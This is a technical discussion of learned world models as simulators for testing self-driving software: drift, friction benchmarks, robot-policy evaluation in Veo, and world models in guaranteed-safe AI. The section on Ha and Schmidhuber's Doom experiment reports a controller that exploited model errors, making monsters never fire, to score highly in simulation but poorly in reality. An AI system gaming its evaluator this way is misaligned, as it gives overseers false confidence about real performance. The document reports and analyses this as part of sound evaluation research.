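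Suppose the car in the wet-road example brakes as hard as it can from 15 m/s. After one second the simulator predicts a speed of 7.2 m/s, but the log shows 10.1 m/s. The residual of 2.9 m/s is far too large to be measurement noise. If the driver instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the real and simulated roads both have enough grip, so the two cars slow down equally and the residual is close to zero. The friction error could therefore stay hidden through thousands of miles of careful driving in the rain, even though a single emergency stop would reveal it.

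Logs are also poor evidence about how other people would have reacted if the car had driven differently. If the driving software brakes later in the simulator than the car did in the recording, the recorded pedestrian still walks as if the car had braked early. The engineer can check a simulated pedestrian's next step against the recording only while the simulated situation is nearly the same as the recorded one, and an adversarial search soon produces situations that differ too much for this comparison.

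## Learned world models as driving simulators

Driving recordings can also be used to build a simulator. A neural network trained on enough video can continue a recorded scene after the car leaves its recorded path, and generate a pedestrian who responds to the change. A *world model* is any model that predicts what follows from a state and an action, so CARLA, whose programmers wrote its physics by hand, is one too. A *learned world model* gets its rules from data. An engineer who doubts the tyre friction in CARLA can look up its value, but a learned model usually doesn't store friction as a separate number.

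### From one frame to the next

A typical model works on compressed images. An encoder turns the camera images at time $t$ into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, $z_t$. A network then gives a probability distribution for the next latent state, based on the earlier ones and the car's action $a_t$:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_t, a_t)$$

The simulator draws one $z_{t+1}$ from this distribution, and a decoder turns it into images. The driving software uses the images to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats.

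*ZYT-World* (2026) describes such a loop for a car with seven cameras, where the action is the driving software's planned movement. The generator has to keep pace with the software, and it produces four frames a second on two graphics processors. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3.75 metres between frames.

After a few steps of simulation, much of a world model's input is its own earlier output. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), researchers still mostly start with open-loop evaluation, which hides the effect of this feedback because the model makes each prediction from recorded history.

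### Drift, vanishing objects and unusual actions

Feedback makes small errors grow, which is called *drift*. As an invented example, suppose the network runs ten steps a second, and each step enlarges the existing error in a cyclist's position by 5% and adds another centimetre. The cyclist is 33 centimetres out of place after two seconds and 9.7 metres after eight. Without the 5% growth, the error after eight seconds would be 80 centimetres. Waymo (2026) acknowledges in *The Waymo World Model*, the announcement of its own learned simulator, that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable.

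If a simulated cyclist turns left where the recorded one did not, the simulation may still be realistic, because the real cyclist could have turned left. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues against penalising a model for missing the recorded future when several safe futures were possible. To measure drift, a tester therefore has to distinguish unlikely futures from impossible ones, which is hard.

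Objects in a learned world model can also appear or vanish. CARLA keeps a list of every object, so a van stays in the scene until the program removes it. A model that only predicts images may lose a cyclist who passes behind the van, so some developers add a memory. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reconstructs the observed scene as a 3D cloud of small coloured blobs, then renders them from the car's new position to guide the generator. The blobs cover only what the cameras saw, and the generator fills in the rest.

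Actions that are rare in the recordings cause a different problem. Human drivers seldom brake hard on an empty road, so most hard braking in the recordings happens when something is in the way. A network trained on this data could learn to draw an obstacle whenever the car brakes hard. An adversarial search or a faulty driving system tends to produce the kind of action that the recordings lack.

Waymo says that simulators which only reconstruct recorded scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its learned model stays realistic and consistent. But a realistic image can still misrepresent what would have happened on the simulated route.

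Recordings also contain few crashes, and a model that has hardly seen a collision has little basis for predicting one.

### The game agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran an optimiser inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds), and the level counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs is more than 750.

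"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a network to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. It then used CMA-ES to train a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the learned game. In early experiments, the controller found tricks that don't work in the real game. In some runs it moved so that the monsters never fired, and in others it moved so that a fireball that had begun to form disappeared.

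Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller steers into states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the model's hidden memory, which gave it an advantage over a player, who sees only the predicted scene.

They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and tested each resulting controller in the real game. The figures are means and standard deviations:

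| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than random play in the real game. Across the five settings, the correlation between the two scores is −0.91, so a team that picked the controller with the highest simulated score would have picked one of the worst. (Each controller faced a different version of the learned game, which partly explains the reversal.)

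Randomness helped because the network predicts the future as a mixture of several bell curves, and in this game one might stand for "the monster fires" and another for "the monster waits". At a temperature of 0.1, the model never switched to a future in which monsters fired, so the controller survived whatever it did and learned nothing about dodging. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved erratically. A trick that depends on a precise sequence of predictions then stops working, because the next state may differ from the one the trick relies on.

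The added randomness made the learned game harder than the real one but did not correct the model, which still could not track how many monsters there were. At a setting of 1.30, the game was so hard that the controller learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they could test in the real game. For a driving simulator, the equivalent would be tests with a real car.

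The controller was trained to survive, so it exploited errors that made the game too easy, which led to false confidence. Developers who train driving software inside a world model run the same risk. A search for crashes instead exploits errors that make crashes too likely, so it tends to produce false alarms.

### Friction in generated video

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cars in generated videos obey the physics of tyres and suspension. Its reference footage comes from two connected simulators, in which CARLA drew the images and CarSim, an engineering program for analysing vehicle dynamics, computed the car's motion. The footage covers every combination of five vehicle types, four friction coefficients, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 locations and three sun angles, or 10,080 set-ups. Two clips that differ only in friction therefore show what friction alone should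 change.

The team scored 12 video world models. For each generated clip, software tracked patches of the image from frame to frame to work out how the car had moved, and the team compared this with CarSim's record. One measure checks the physical limit on a tyre's grip,

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the car's forward and sideways acceleration. This check would catch the error in the wet-road example. Stopping from 15 m/s in 14.3 metres takes a deceleration of about 7.8 m/s², and a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows only 4.9. It would miss a model whose cars brake too weakly, since weak braking never exceeds the limit. Other measures cover that case by comparing paired clips: does the motion change in the right direction, by the right amount and in the right pattern when the road gets more slippery?

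Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference on the car's path, and none reached 92% of it on dynamics. Because these thresholds differ, the figures alone don't show that the models are worse at dynamics. Standard measures of visual quality correlated only weakly with correct dynamics, so a sharp, stable video is poor evidence that the car in it brakes correctly. The team's own score agreed closely with human judgement.

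CarSim is itself a simulator, although its developers have validated its equations. These clips also use a camera fixed to the car so that the bodywork stays in view, which makes pitch and roll visible but differs from the input driving software normally receives.

### How developers create dangerous events

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's driving actions, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, and a driver going the wrong way.

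The announcement contains no figures comparing the simulations with real driving. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluations.

One of Waymo's generated clips shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. About two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road, then drove into it. The company could therefore generate images of a flood before the accident, but it has not said whether it tested the driving software on flooded 40 mph roads or whether a simulated car would float. *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS keynote abstract, claims that the underlying model can represent complex physical properties such as those of water, but making water look right is easier than computing the force it exerts on a car.

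Wayve, a British developer of driving software, takes a similar approach. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video from several camera views to match the car's motion, other road users, weather and road type that engineers specify. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and a mode for creating safety-critical "what-if" cases. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's claim that early studies found close agreement with real driving and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold, but it gives no correlation or sample size. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

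In November, NVIDIA (2026) released open models for interactive simulation in its Cosmos 3 family. The smaller Cosmos 3 Nano had already come second to DrivingWorld in the vehicle-dynamics benchmark, which compared the models with CarSim, not with real driving. NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST have also presented BirdDreams. According to Dobler (2026), it makes surrounding traffic react to the car's manoeuvres, which a replayed recording can't do.

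Xiaomi's paper explains in most detail where the dangerous events come from. Because real recordings contain few collisions, the team added two kinds of artificial footage to the training data:

- In CARLA, they changed the behaviour of the ego vehicle, or placed another vehicle near it and changed that one's behaviour, while keeping the map, weather and background traffic the same.
- With an open-source video generator, they started from 10,000 real clips and added new hazards, weather and reactions through written prompts. They reviewed each prompt for consistency, including reaction time and braking distance, and people then checked the generated videos.

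The world model therefore learned some of its crashes from other simulators. Wang and colleagues note that CARLA's game-engine vehicle model was not intended as a reference for vehicle dynamics. If CARLA's cars skid unrealistically, the learned model may reproduce the error in photorealistic detail.

Xiaomi also trained a driving policy inside the world model and tested it on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded real drives. A good score there would show that the policy had learned something useful, but a policy can learn ordinary driving well in a simulator that gets rare, dangerous scenes wrong. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting results on rare events separately, because average city driving is a weak test.

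### Checking the same scene in video and in reality

Waabi, a developer of self-driving lorries, says on its website that the most direct way to measure a simulator's realism is to compare how a vehicle drives in identical simulated and real scenarios. Comparing statistics over all scenarios, such as the share with hard braking, gives weaker evidence. In the four-mode tests of the scaled car, for example, the simulated and real totals were similar, but the failures never occurred on the same course.

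The most thorough comparison of a video world model with real trials was done with robot arms. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see, given a starting image and a series of planned arm positions. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl.

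The team tested policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction in ordinary conditions. A policy acted for eight seconds in the generated video, people judged whether it had succeeded, and the team compared its success rate with the real robot's. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

They measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this takes the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and finds the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.1, so the result is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3,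 or about 0.07. This is small even though every prediction is far too low. That may not matter to a team choosing between policies, but a team that has to show a success rate of 99% can't use such predictions without correcting them against real trials.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that had done best in ordinary conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least and a new object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86.

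That correlation is based on very few data points. If it was calculated from the four kinds of change alone, two unrelated sets of four numbers would correlate at least as strongly about 7% of the time. All the policies did badly when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart.

Choromanski and colleagues also searched for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when asked to close the laptop. They rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. The examples show that a video model can reveal a real fault before anyone is at risk. The researchers don't report how many predicted faults failed to recur, or how often the robot was safe in the video but unsafe in reality, so the model's error rate can't be calculated from these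 examples.

The 80 paired scenes could partly answer that question, but the paper reports each policy's success rate on them without counting the scenes in which the two verdicts agreed.

People watching the videos also noticed errors in the simulation. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The simulator was particularly weak at modeling contact with small objects, and the team leaves generating consistent videos of a minute or more to future work. Driving involves less contact than grasping objects, but a near miss depends on distances that are just as easy to get wrong.

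### Who checks the world model?

Developers already use AI models as critics, but mostly not to check the simulator itself. In the Veo study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the proposed safety tests and kept those that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. It did not judge whether the resulting videos were correct.

Searches and checks that can expose a world model's errors differ mainly in where the right answer comes from:

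| Check | What it can expose | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained in the learned Doom level | States in which the model is too easy | The real game |
| VehDyn's grid of conditions | Wrong response to friction, speed or vehicle type | CarSim |
| What-If World, a benchmark that changes one detail of a prompt | A change in the wrong direction | Known physics |
| Veo safety tests | Unsafe behaviour by the robot | Real props, for selected scenes |
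| Review of Xiaomi's training prompts and videos | Impossible weather, reactions or braking distances | The reviewers' judgement |

An optimiser found the model's errors only in the first, and it did so by accident while maximising its score. Ha and Schmidhuber also suggest a deliberate version for harder environments, which rewards the controller for the model's prediction error in the real environment. The controller would then seek out the situations that the model predicts worst, and the new data could improve the model. This is the discrepancy search applied to a learned model. It is harmless in a video game, but a car with that reward would seek out situations on real roads that its model predicts badly.

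A cheaper option, since no real car has to drive, is to train several world models and search for scenes in which they disagree. However, the search misses any mistake that all the models share, and shared training data makes such mistakes more likely. If ordinary driving footage mostly shows cars crossing shallow water without trouble, every model trained on it may predict that a car can cross deep water too.

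A critic model can have the same gaps. In the Veo study, Gemini models captioned Veo's training videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the safety tests, and the robot's policy also came from the Gemini family. The team plans to replace the human scorers with vision-language models. The human scoring and the real trials were the independent parts of the evaluation, so this change would leave the real trials as the main safeguard.

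Training on simulator output creates a similar overlap. If a world model learned to simulate crashes from CARLA data, its agreement with CARLA is weak evidence that it simulates them accurately. Including real driving data in the training set doesn't establish accuracy either because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a generated observation remains synthetic even when its appearance comes from real measurements.

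Engineers could test which errors a critic misses by inserting errors deliberately. For example, they could take footage of a real emergency stop, shorten the braking distance by a third, and check whether the critic flags it. The result would apply only to the kinds of error they thought to insert. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a brief for policymakers, concludes that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for deployment in safety-critical use.

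### World models in guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a world model to support a proof about an AI system's safety. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Falsification looks for one counterexample, whereas the verifier has to rule out all of them, or at least limit their probability.

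Braking gives a simple illustration. Let the world model state that friction is never below $\mu_{\min}$, and let the specification require the car to stop within the clear distance $d$ ahead. If reaction time is ignored, any car that keeps to

$$v \le \sqrt{2\mu_{\min}\,g\,d}$$

meets the specification, and the proof takes one line. With $\mu_{\min} = 0.5$ and 20 metres of clear road, the limit is 14 m/s. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car at that speed needs 100 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, and the car would still crash.

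Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and they rank ways of building one. Above having no explicit model at all, the options run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. Developers use a trained simulator that works as a black box.
2. A learned system generates candidate causal models, and testers check that it gives enough probability to models that scientists have already proposed.
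3. Human experts fully audit the causal models.
4. Someone proves that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physical laws.
5. The proof relies on no particular world model and has to hold in every possible world.

The video simulators from Waymo, Wayve and Xiaomi belong on the first level. At the second or third level, experts could check whether the model includes friction and what values it allows on a wet road, instead of judging whether a video looks right. That would be a real improvement for braking, because engineers have measured tyre friction for decades, but experts know much less about how a frightened pedestrian behaves. Auditors can also overlook a relevant factor, just as a search can't vary a parameter that nobody included.

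A defender of the framework can reply that the world model need not be precise, as long as it accurately represents its uncertainty. A model that allows any friction coefficient down to 0.05 would cover ice as well as rain. The speed limit for 20 metres of clear road would then be 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h, in all weather. To drive faster and keep the guarantee, the car would need evidence about the current road, such as a friction measurement from its own wheels.
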